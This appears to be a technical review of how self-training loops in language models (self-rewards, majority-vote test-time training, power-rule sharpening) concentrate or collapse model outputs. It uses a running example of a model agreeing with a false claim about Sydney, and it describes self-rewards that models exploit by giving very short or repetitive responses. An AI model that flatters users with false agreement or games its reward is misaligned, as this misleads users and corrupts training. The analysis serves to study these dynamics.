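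| Frozen | Frozen | 1 + 1/β | 65% | 65% |

All four loops train on the model's own outputs and select with the same kind of self-reward and the same penalty. After ten rounds, one loop produces a model that is almost certain to agree, while another produces one that agrees 65% of the time. Exact copying, which is also self-training, leaves the rate at 60%. Self-training therefore leads to near-certainty only when it selects for what is already likely and each round builds on the last.

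Very strong selection can sharpen a tendency in one round as much as weaker selection does over several. With β = 0.1, the exponent for a single round is 11, which raises agreement from 60% to 98.9%. Freezing both the reward and the reference therefore limits the drift only if the penalty is also fairly strong.

Some published methods do refresh the reference. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the latest model both generates the replies for the vote and serves as the reference for the next update. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the fastest case in the table, where the latest model provides both the self-reward and the reference in each round.

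Fu and colleagues prove that, with enough samples per round, the final model gives its most likely response a high probability on most prompts. The influence of poor coverage in the starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They present this as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its biases.

The theorem does not support that reading, because it guarantees only that the final model is confident in its favourite response, whatever that response is. A final model that agreed about Sydney 99.9% of the time would satisfy the guarantee on that prompt. The theorem also assumes that in every round the favourite keeps some minimum probability and a minimum lead over its closest rival.

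### Measured changes over several rounds

Experiments that follow a model through several rounds usually measure entropy rather than how often one behaviour occurs. Sumit and colleagues recorded the average entropy per token of the answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for its own training. Over four rounds, it fell 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). On average, each round's entropy was 79.5% of the previous round's.

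As a rough comparison, four rounds of the power rule with an exponent of 2 reduce the entropy of a 60–40 split by 98%. The two figures measure different things, but the real loop was clearly slower.

Sumit and colleagues then changed the loop in various ways to measure how much each part contributed to the drop.

| Training procedure | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard loop: two passes over the answers, top-p of 0.95 | 79.5% |
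| More confident half of the answers, two passes | 83.0% |
| Top-p switched off | 85.6% |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% |
| One pass over the answers | 94.4% |
| One pass, top-p switched off | 100.3% |
| Half of the answers replaced with the dataset's own | 131.3% |

Entropy stayed flat with one pass over untruncated samples, as the theory of exact copying predicts. A second pass has a large effect because it moves the model further towards the one answer the model happened to draw for each question.

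The effect of the top-p cut-off grew from round to round. With a top-p of 0.95, the software always picks a token that has a probability of at least 95%. This was true of 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

In a direct test of selection, training on the more confident half of the answers reduced entropy faster than training on a random half. Sumit and colleagues treat this result as a warning because it comes from a single run. The runs with top-p switched off were also single runs, while the other rows are averages of three runs.

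The standard loop made the model more confident without making it more accurate. Its score on a multiple-choice test went from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

A larger model shows the same downward trend. *No Model Required* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own text for six generations and tracks an estimate of how unpredictable the text is. Unpredictability fell fastest when the training text was unfiltered and slowest when the text was chosen by that same estimate. Selection can therefore slow concentration or speed it up, depending on what it favours.

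Whether a model counts as more concentrated can also depend on the measure. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, samples of 13,000 words then had 24% fewer distinct words. But the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half, which raised their collision entropy by 0.91 bits.

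Both changes can happen at once because they concern different words. Rare words disappeared, while the most common ones, mainly words like "the" and "of", became less dominant. At lower training temperatures, both measures fell. The result at a temperature of 1 is hard to call sharpening, which would have made the most common words more dominant. It fits better with copying that loses rare words by chance.

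### Imperfect fitting

The idealised calculations assume that each round reaches its target distribution, but real training can stop well short of it. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall in *Sharpen Without Search* by training models towards a power distribution with an exponent of 4.

They estimated the exponent the model had actually absorbed by comparing its token probabilities before and after training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, absorbed an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on how strongly the training also tied each next-token distribution to the teacher's. Ordinary distillation, which matched the teacher one token at a time at a temperature of 0.25, gave 1.14.

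These differences would compound over many rounds. If every round multiplied the log-odds by the full 4, agreement would rise from 60% to above 99% in two rounds. The same rise would take four rounds at 2.02 and 14 at 1.19. These figures are only a rough guide, because the measured exponents describe tokens rather than whole responses and come from a single stage of training.

The trained model's exponent was 2.02 on text it wrote itself, but only 1.21 on text the model wrote before training. A loop could therefore appear to sharpen slowly or quickly depending on which text the researchers used to measure it.

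Random error also makes real loops depart from the ideal. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) study loops in which an external verifier selects the data. They prove that if every round uses the same amount of data, the model's reward can stay a fixed distance below the best achievable, no matter how many rounds are run, because the noise in each update never fades. Increasing the amount of data from round to round removes the gap.

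In one case that can be solved exactly, errors from early rounds fade because the verifier keeps moving the model towards the same target. Under the power rule, errors grow when the developers refresh both the self-reward and the reference. With an exponent of 2, any error in the log-odds doubles every round. If bad luck in the first round left agreement at 49% instead of 69%, later rounds would drive it towards zero.

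## Which majority wins: wordings, answers or traits

The two-reply calculations gave each behaviour a single wording, but real replies can express the same behaviour in many wordings. The runaway argument's second premise is that the behaviour is the favourite at the level where selection acts. With many wordings, this premise can be true for one selection rule and false for another, even with the same starting model.

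### One stock sentence against seventy wordings

Suppose the model agrees about Sydney 30% of the time. One stock sentence has a probability of 20%, and ten other agreeing replies have a probability of 1% each. The remaining 70% is split evenly among seventy wordings of the correction.

Selection by likelihood compares individual wordings. Under the power rule with an exponent of 2, the stock sentence gets a weight of 0.2² = 0.04 and every other reply gets 0.01² = 0.0001. The seventy corrections together weigh 0.007, so agreement rises from 30% to 85% in one round and to 99.96% in the next. With best-of-4 selection by likelihood, agreement rises from 30% to 64% in the first round, 98% in the second and above 99.9% in the third.

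Voting between the two behaviours has the opposite effect. With a majority of three, agreement falls to 22%, 12%, 4% and then 0.5% over four rounds.

The difference comes from which replies the rule treats as the same, not from voting itself. If the vote counted exact wordings, the stock sentence would win in any large sample, because it is twenty times as common as each of the other wordings.

This can be written as a formula. If a behaviour's wordings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the power rule applied to wordings gives the behaviour a weight of

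p₁^α + p₂^α + …,

while the same rule applied to whole behaviours gives it

(p₁ + p₂ + …)^α.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the same two expressions to explain why sharpening whole responses differs from lowering the temperature. If K wordings share a behaviour's total probability P equally, the first weight equals P^α / K^(α−1). Splitting correction across seventy wordings therefore divides its weight by 70 at α = 2 and by 343,000 at α = 4.

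Even a rare behaviour can therefore win. Suppose the model can agree in only one sentence, which has a probability of 2%, while 98 different corrections have a probability of 1% each. Applying the power rule repeatedly with an exponent of 2 raises the probability of agreement to 4% after one round, 14% after two, 72% after three and 99.9% after four.

Researchers knew about this problem before they studied it in self-training. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable option. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same idea, but they compete for probability, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one that has fewer synonyms.

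One remedy is to group replies by meaning before scoring them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, EMPO, which rewards each reply in proportion to the size of its group. In the Sydney example, corrections would get a reward of 0.7 and agreements 0.3. With a penalty of β = 0.2, one round would multiply the odds of correction by exp(0.4/0.2), about 7.4, and cut agreement from 30% to 5%.

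The result depends on how finely the software groups the replies. Suppose it splits the corrections into blunt ones (25%), apologetic ones (25%) and ones that suggest a trip to Canberra (20%). Agreement is then the largest group, and the same training raises it to 37%.

### Sharpening the distribution of final answers

In mathematics and programming, the final answer is a natural unit to compare. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) proposes sharpening the distribution of final answers instead of complete outputs. It studies reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before giving an answer. Power sampling, which draws responses from the power distribution without training, treats each combination of trace and answer as a separate output. If ten derivations reach the same correct answer, it still favours the more probable derivations over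 the others.

Their method first adds up an answer's probability over all the traces that could lead to it. If p(z, a) is the probability of trace z followed by answer a, the total is

m(a) = Σ p(z, a), summed over all z,

and the new target gives each answer a probability proportional to m(a)^α. As α grows, the target concentrates on the answer with the largest total, which is also the answer that a majority vote would pick in a very large sample.

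Summing over every possible trace is infeasible, but the sum can be avoided when α is a whole number K. Then m(a)^K equals the average, over sets of K independently drawn traces, of the product of answer a's probabilities after each trace. The software therefore draws K traces and writes a single answer. It chooses each token by multiplying the token's probabilities after each of the K traces, so a token needs some probability after every trace to be chosen.

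The table compares percentage accuracy on competition-style maths, short Python functions (HumanEval+) and contest programming (LiveCodeBench). The voting and marginal-sharpening rows both use 32 traces per problem.

| Model | Method | Maths | Python functions | Contest programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | One ordinary sample | 80.6 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| | Power sampling | 76.2 | 71.3 | 23.4 |
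| | Majority vote | 92.0 | 75.6 | 22.9 |
| | Marginal sharpening | 90.8 | 75.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | One ordinary sample | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| | Power sampling | 65–69 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| | Majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| | Marginal sharpening | 84.0 | 92.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | One ordinary sample | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| | Majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| | Marginal sharpening | 92.4 | 87.8 | 34.3 |

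(The paper gives two different figures for power sampling with Qwen3-4B on maths. With Qwen3-8B, power sampling took more than four hours per prompt and did not finish.)

Voting did best on maths, where software can recognise equivalent answers. It helped less with programs, because two programs can do the same thing without matching character for character. With the smallest model on contest programming, voting barely improved on a single sample, while marginal sharpening gained about five points. Marginal sharpening was also much faster than power sampling, taking between 45 seconds and 3 minutes per problem, depending on the maximum length, with Qwen3-4B on the Python functions, compared with 9 to 115 minutes.

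Marginal sharpening adds up the probabilities of reasoning traces that lead to the same wording, but its exact target still counts two wordings of the same answer separately. Suppose the model replies about Sydney without reasoning first. There are no traces to add up, so with K = 2 the target is the power rule applied to wordings, which raises agreement from 30% to 85%.

The practical algorithm gives a different result because it works one token at a time. With no reasoning and K = 2, it amounts to a temperature of 0.5. If every agreement starts with "Sure" and every correction with "Actually", agreement falls to 16%.

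Arzhantsev and colleagues tested how much this approximation matters in contest programming by comparing it with a more exact version. On the 62 problems where both versions produced usable code, the programs were identical in 41 cases and differed in the other 21 only in details such as variable names or equivalent ways of writing the same logic. In these cases the reasoning probably determines the solution before the answer begins, which isn't true of a direct reply about Sydney.

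The experiments changed only how the software draws answers. Repeatedly training on those answers should make the best-supported answer more common, but the experiments did not test this.

### When an average hides the majority

The average agreement rate also may not predict the effect of repeated voting, even when the vote groups replies correctly. If a model agrees 60% of the time on every prompt, repeated voting raises its agreement rate to 100%. The rate stays at 60% for a model that always agrees on 60% of prompts and never on the rest, because whether it agrees doesn't vary within any prompt.

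In general, with two behaviours and enough samples per vote, a behaviour's final average equals the share of prompts where it started as the majority. The table gives some examples.

| Starting agreement rate on each prompt | Starting average | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every prompt | 60% | 100% |
| 100% on 60% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 0% |
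| 90% on 30% of prompts, 40% on the rest | 55% | 30% |
| 55% on 70% of prompts, 5% on the rest | 40% | 70% |

In the last two rows, the behaviour that is more common on average becomes less common. Selection by likelihood favours the mode on each prompt, whether or not it shows the majority behaviour.

The average can also start by moving away from its final value. Suppose a model agrees 70% of the time on 30% of prompts and 48% of the time on the others. Under a majority of three, the average rises from 55% to 59% in three rounds, because the 70% prompts move quickly while the 48% prompts hardly change. It then falls to 30% by the tenth round. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows the same kind of reversal in voting without training. Extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows.

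Developers can get some warning by drawing two replies to each prompt. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyses voting on questions with two outcomes and a fixed model. If a model agrees at rate q on a given prompt, two independent replies differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The two replies would differ on 48% of prompts for the model that agrees 60% of the time everywhere, and on none for the model that always agrees on some prompts and never on others.

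Two replies per prompt are not always enough to predict the result. Suppose a model agrees in 60% of its replies on average, and its two replies differ on 24% of prompts. The model might always agree on 36% of prompts, never agree on 16%, and be almost evenly divided on the other 48%. If agreement is slightly ahead on those divided prompts, the final average is 84%. If it is slightly behind, the final average is 36%. Liu's formulas show that these are the highest and lowest final averages possible for a model with those starting figures.

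The prediction treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same network. He et al. found that training on some problems could change the answers to others. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, 2026) also reports that the majority vote became more accurate after training without correct answers, and that the model solved problems it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. The starting majorities therefore give a baseline prediction, but learning across prompts can change the outcome.

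### Traits that come in degrees

Agreement and correction are separate categories, but a trait such as warmth comes in degrees. Narrowing reduces the spread around the most common degree, while intensification moves typical replies towards a stronger one. People may describe both as a model becoming "more" like itself, but they have different causes.

Suppose the model's replies to a prompt are graded from 1 (cold) to 5 (effusive), and 3 is the most common grade. The table compares the power rule, applied to the grades with an exponent of 2, and a reward that increases by 1 per grade, where β = 1. The entries for each grade are percentages.

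| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 3.15 |
| Power rule, one round | 0.9 | 14.5 | 58.2 | 22.7 | 3.6 | 3.14 |
| Power rule, three rounds | <0.1 | 0.4 | 97.4 | 2.3 | <0.1 | 3.02 |
| Reward for warmth, one round | 0.4 | 3.9 | 21.1 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 4.09 |

The power rule makes moderate warmth almost universal and nearly eliminates the most effusive replies. Rewarding warmth makes grade 5 the most common grade after one round.

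Raising a normal distribution to the power α divides its variance by α and leaves its mean unchanged, whereas a reward that rises linearly with warmth shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. If a distribution has two peaks, raising it to higher powers eventually favours the taller one, even if the lower peak is wider and holds more of the probability.

Narrowing can still raise the average degree if the most common degree is already the strongest. It can also do so if the vote groups grades coarsely. For example, if a vote treats grades 3 to 5 as "warm" and the others as "cold", warm replies win, the cold ones disappear, and the average rises from 3.15 to 3.6. It stops there because the vote rewards all warm replies equally, which leaves the mix of grades among them unchanged.

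To tell narrowing from intensification, researchers need to score how strongly each reply shows the trait, as Roe and colleagues did on a scale of 1 to 100, and look at the spread of the scores as well as the average.

### How different self-rewards change length and repetition

Self-rewards can also intensify a trait unintentionally if the score happens to rise with it. He et al. trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems with each of five self-rewards, tuning the training settings separately for each. The differences in results mostly follow from the reward formulas.

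| Self-reward | What it measures | Main change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The product of all the token probabilities | Responses became very short |
| Average log-probability | The average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Responses became repetitive |
| Negative token entropy | How certain the model is of each next token, on average | Responses became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | How far each next-token distribution is from uniform, on average | Performance declined slowly |
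| Majority vote | Whether the final answer matches the most common one | Performance declined slowly |

Scoring responses by sequence probability favours short ones, as in Mittal and colleagues' experiment, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003.

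The next two rewards use averages, which removes this direct penalty on length. He et al. call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy". But once a model starts repeating a phrase, each next token is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. Adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.11 without improving the solution.

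Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, the token the model chose contributes only one part in 50,000. The score rises mainly when unlikely tokens become even less likely, and a more probable response does not always score higher. He and colleagues regard this as a less aggressive way to sharpen a model than maximising probability directly, which fits the slow decline.

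Majority voting scores only the final answer, so a short solution and a long one get the same reward if they reach the same answer.

Separate experiments support much of this account. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced self-certainty as a training reward and compared it with the alternatives. Rewarding the log-probability of the whole response quickly made Qwen2.5-3B's responses shorter and less accurate. Rewarding the average log-probability made the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses too long. An entropy reward led the smaller model to produce the same character whatever the prompt. Self-certainty improved both models' accuracy without such a collapse.

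Results on programming are less favourable to self-certainty. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They tested four rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most probable tokens. Although all four were averaged over tokens, they all made responses much shorter. Average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 at step 100 with a reward for passing test cases.

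Accuracy fell most under the self-certainty reward, to 9.3% on a coding benchmark by step 200. Under the reward for passing tests, it reached 15.4% by step 100. The ranking of rewards by He and colleagues therefore does not hold for this model and task.

A likely explanation is that the model can raise an average either by adding very predictable tokens, which leads to repetition, or by removing uncertain ones, which shortens responses. Jin and colleagues saw some of both, with repetition increasing and words associated with reasoning becoming less than half as frequent. A model that starts with very long reasoning has a lot of uncertain text to remove.

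By step 100, the average response was between a seventh and a tenth of its earlier length, because the rewards kept favouring shorter responses. This change was therefore not a narrowing around the most common length.

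## Majority voting and the point at which one answer becomes fixed

Majority voting scores only the final answer, so its effect on a single question is easier to follow than that of other self-rewards. If training continues, one answer may gain nearly all the probability, and further training then no longer changes which answer dominates. Researchers call this state lock-in.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

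The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. As *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) describes the procedure, the model writes several responses to a question, software extracts their final answers and groups equivalent ones, and a majority vote determines the rewards. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

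The update usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight replies agree about Sydney, the average reward is 0.625, so each agreement scores +0.77 and each correction scores −1.29. If all eight replies agree, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

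Mehrish and Vascon tested TTRL on 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 47.9% to 85.0% on a set of 500 maths problems but fell from 23.5% to 21.2% on a set of hard science questions.

A wrong label does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 12, and eight responses give 15 three times, 10 twice, and 9, 14 and 12 once each. The vote wrongly rewards the three 15s and gives the correct response nothing, but it also rightly withholds reward from the other four wrong responses, so half of the rewards are right. With the Sydney prompt, the wrong responses all give the same answer, agreement, so if agreement wins the vote, every reward is wrong.

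### The proof that the first majority wins

He et al. prove that when this process is applied to a single question, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to one.

With the penalised objective from earlier sections, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). The updated model becomes the reference for the next step, so the odds grow by the same factor again. With β = 1, agreement rises from 60% to 80%, 92%, 97% and 99% in four steps. The responses that give the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another.

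The theorem applies only when training refreshes the reference at every step. With a frozen reference and β = 1, agreement stops rising at about 80%, however long training continues.

He et al. also make two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer never changes, which they justify by noting that large samples make the vote reliable. But their training runs normally used only eight responses per question. With eight responses from a model that agrees 60% of the time and corrects otherwise, corrections win about 29% of votes if ties are broken at random.

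The second assumption, as the theorem states it, is that every step raises the majority answer's probability. This is too weak to guarantee that the probability converges to one. For example, it could rise from 60% to 65%, 67.5%, 68.75% and so on, increasing at every step but never passing 70%. The proof in the appendix guarantees convergence by adding a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

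The stated speed of convergence does not hold in general. According to the theorem, the gap between the majority's probability and one shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) per step, which is 0.37 when β is 1. The appendix derives this factor only for the case where every step reaches the ideal update, and even then it is exact only in the limit as the majority's probability approaches one. With β at 1, the first step from 60% cuts the gap from 40 points to about 20, a factor of 0.49.

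The proof also reverses one inequality by using the faster shrinkage near the end as a guarantee for the whole run. Using the slower shrinkage at the start repairs the argument. The gap still shrinks geometrically, but at a lower guaranteed rate. Partial updates slow the shrinkage much further. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the ideal, each step near the end multiplies the gap by 0.94, so cutting the gap tenfold takes about 35 steps instead of two or three.

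The formula is a poor guide to the actual runs, since most of them had no penalty. Their speed depended on settings such as the learning rate.

He and colleagues tested this convergence on four maths problems, training on each one separately. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the responses, gained share at each of the first ten steps, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore take over without starting with a majority, as long as it is more common than any other. But the test used 1,024 responses per step, which removes almost all the noise from the vote, so it provides little evidence about whether the most common answer stays the same with eight responses.

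A second study trained a model on 25 problems, again one at a time, for 100 updates each, with eight responses per update. The reward was the response's average log-probability rather than a vote, so this tests sharpening more generally. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was correct. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The best predictor of the outcome was whether the highest-reward response was usually correct during training.

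### One half as a tipping point

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, use a simpler model to show why a small lead grows. They divide the answers to a question into correct and incorrect, and calculate the average effect of a GRPO update. They prove that the probability of the correct answer always rises if it is above one half and always falls if it is below.

With three replies per vote, the formula is short. If p is the probability of one answer, the average change in its log-odds is proportional to

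p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive above one half, negative below it and zero at one half. A model at 50% therefore has no average tendency to move, but any deviation from 50% grows. The idealised majority-of-three rule has the same tipping point.

The formula gives 0.005 at 51%, 0.048 at 60%, 0.096 at 79% and 0.010 at 99%. Training is therefore slow near an even split, fastest at about 79% (on the log-odds scale), and slow again near certainty, where nearly every group of replies is unanimous.

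The tipping point is at one half only because the model has two groups of answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, the two-group model predicts that the correct answer will disappear. But the correct answer would usually win a real vote, because votes for different wrong answers are counted separately. With several answers, the tipping point is where the two most common answers are equally likely.

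Yang and colleagues use the theoretical model to argue for training two language models on each other's votes. The boundary is then where their probabilities of answering correctly sum to one. If one language model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the other 20%, the sum is above one, and the theory predicts that both will converge to the correct answer. If trained only on its own votes, the second would converge to a wrong answer.

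### The race between two close answers

These formulas describe average behaviour, but each vote in a real run uses only a few samples, so the runner-up can win by chance. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens.

When two answers are almost level, the average push towards the leader is tiny, so the first few votes are close to coin tosses. An answer that wins some of them by chance gains a small lead, which improves its chances in the next vote. Before long, the lead is too large for chance to reverse.

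Suppose first that an update to one answer has no side effects on the others. For small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is then

Φᶜ(gap / (σ√η)).

The gap is the difference between the two answers' initial log-probabilities. The step size is η, and σ measures how much noise the votes add during the race. Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x. The formula gives a probability of 50% when the two answers start tied, and this probability falls quickly as the gap grows.

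They simulate a question with ten options, where B and D lead and are close to each other. With eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up wins in 30% of runs, which means the gap between the two is about half a standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Doubling the gap or dividing the step size by four would cut the runner-up's chance to about 15%. In 90% of the simulated runs, the last change of lead comes long before the question locks in.

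The same formula applies to the Sydney prompt. With two possible replies and eight samples per vote, σ is about 0.49 if each reward is measured against the group average. The table shows how often correction would then win, even though agreement starts ahead.

| Starting agreement rate | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 28% | 40% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 60% | Almost never | 0.5% |

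The fourth premise of the runaway argument, that chance doesn't reverse the order, therefore usually holds for a model that agrees 60% of the time on a prompt, but often fails for one that agrees 51% of the time. With unlimited samples, models that start at 51% and 49% always end up at opposite extremes, but with eight samples per vote they often end up at the same extreme.

In a real network, an update to one answer also affects the others, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. Suppose B and D are tied and the other eight options are losing votes. The updates that push those options down may also push B down, if the network represents B in a similar way to them. D can then be more likely to win even if it starts slightly behind. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover, and it moves the boundary between B winning and D winning away from an exact tie.

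They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 multiple-choice questions for each model. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In most of the experiments, each run trained on one question and stopped when one letter reached 95% probability.

Before training, the researchers measured how strongly an update to each letter would move the others. They then used these measurements to simulate each run and recorded the predictions. The simulations predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, and the average squared error of their forecast probabilities was 0.057 to 0.084 lower. The simple formula without spillover did badly and needed a step size 12 to 40 times too large to match the results.

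The forecasts were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities. They were underconfident for Qwen2.5-7B and somewhat overconfident for the two smaller models. The theory also covers only cases where two letters lead. When three or more letters were close, one from outside the top two sometimes won, and the researchers had to rely on the full simulation.

Lock-in was very stable. In some experiments, training continued for 300 steps, and the answers to the 1,792 questions that had locked in by then never changed again. These models were small and gave single-letter answers, so the result may not carry over to long written responses.

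Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of up to 64 questions at once. In the sets of 64, the answer that was most common at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when questions did not share a training run. Questions whose answers became fixed early pushed the others towards the same letters. The starting majority therefore predicts the final answer less reliably when many questions share a training run, as they normally do.

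### Early gains and later collapse

Longer runs on many questions depart further from the theorem. He and colleagues compared their majority-vote runs on about 17,000 maths problems with training on the correct answers. At first, majority voting did as well or better on three sets of competition problems. Later, the share of responses matching the majority kept rising while accuracy fell.

Nearly every tested setting of the sampling temperature, the number of responses, the penalty and the number of updates per batch eventually led to a decline, though at very different times. Making 64 small updates from each batch, instead of one, caused a collapse within 20 steps. With 32 responses per question, the collapse took about 180 steps. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed it by only about 40 steps. Even with a fixed reference, a penalty that weak lets the odds of the majority answer grow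 by a factor of exp(200), which is enough to make that answer nearly certain.

Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that tuning affects when collapse happens but cannot prevent it. That may be too strong, since another of their models, a small Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples, stayed stable for its whole run. Yang et al. saw the same late decline in TTRL. By the end of training, TTRL scored about 22 points lower on a maths benchmark than their two-model method.

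The theorem explains the early gains but not the collapse. If every question kept its initial majority answer, accuracy would level off at the share of questions where that answer was correct, rather than fall to almost nothing. In one run, the match between the vote-based rewards and the true ones was close to zero by step 200, which means the majority answer was now wrong on questions the model could once have got right.

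Each step used 64 problems, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps and trained on each problem only once. Changes in the model's answer to a given problem during that pass therefore came mostly from training on the other problems.

Further experiments support this explanation. When He and colleagues kept the number of steps at 600 and varied only the number of problems, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In another run, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other problems still improved.

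They also trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. Those two were easy cases, since training directly on either one had also corrected the model's answer to it. Still, the result shows that training on wrong answers to one question can improve the answers to another.

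### Many questions pulled towards one answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation of why collapse depends on the number of questions. In the basic model, every question has two answers, "plus" and "minus". The log-odds between them are the sum of a part specific to that question and a part shared by all questions. In a language model, the shared part could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

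Suppose half of the questions favour plus at 60% and the other half favour minus at 60%. By the three-reply formula, the first half push the shared part towards plus with a strength of 0.048 and the second half push it equally towards minus, so the two cancel.

Now suppose chance shifts every question slightly towards plus, so that the probabilities of plus become 62% and 42%. The pushes become 0.057 towards plus and 0.039 towards minus. The shared part moves further towards plus, which increases the imbalance.

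This happens only while the model is fairly undecided on the questions, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. If they start at 90% and 10% and shift to 91% and 11%, the push towards minus is stronger and corrects the imbalance. The model is also becoming more confident in its existing answer to each question, which eventually stops the shared drift. The outcome therefore depends on whether the drift flips the answers to the minority questions first.

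The number of questions matters because each one gets only a small share of the training. With twice as many questions, each takes twice as long to become confident, while the shared part gets a push from every batch and does not slow down. Above a critical number of questions, the shared part wins and the model gives the same answer to everything. Ding estimates this number as

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G),

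where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared part, and G measures how undecided the questions are at the start. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number. In one simulation with λ = 0.1, the number was about 536. That is close to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments, but the match means little, because λ was a free choice.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version often collapsed to a single answer, and more often as the number of problems increased. A second version subtracted the network's output for the digits with the two halves swapped from its output for the original order, which cancelled any shift common to all inputs. This version never collapsed, but the collapses returned when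 Ding added a shared bias back.

This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. The numerical predictions, which were based on measurements before training, were much less accurate. They matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In the basic model, questions that start out confident are safe from collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed in one set where almost every question started that way. Ding did not test a large language model.

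### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also look at whole batches but reach a more optimistic result. Using the same responses, they compared the update from majority-vote labels with the update from correct labels on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The two updates pointed in the same direction on average, after allowing for sampling noise.

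The reason is that the errors mostly cancel. A wrong vote adds an error to the update, and if the errors on different questions point in unrelated directions, their sum grows slowly. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size add up to about ten times the size of one, whereas a hundred errors in the same direction add up to a hundred times the size of one. The useful part of the update shares a direction across questions, so it outgrows the errors as the batch gets larger.

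A question's own label also has little effect on the model's output for that question, accounting for less than 1% of the change in batches of 64 to 128 questions. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update was still expected to improve the model's output on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels. They measured how closely the average update matched the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the match at about 1. Flipping the same share based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way turned the update slightly against the correct direction.

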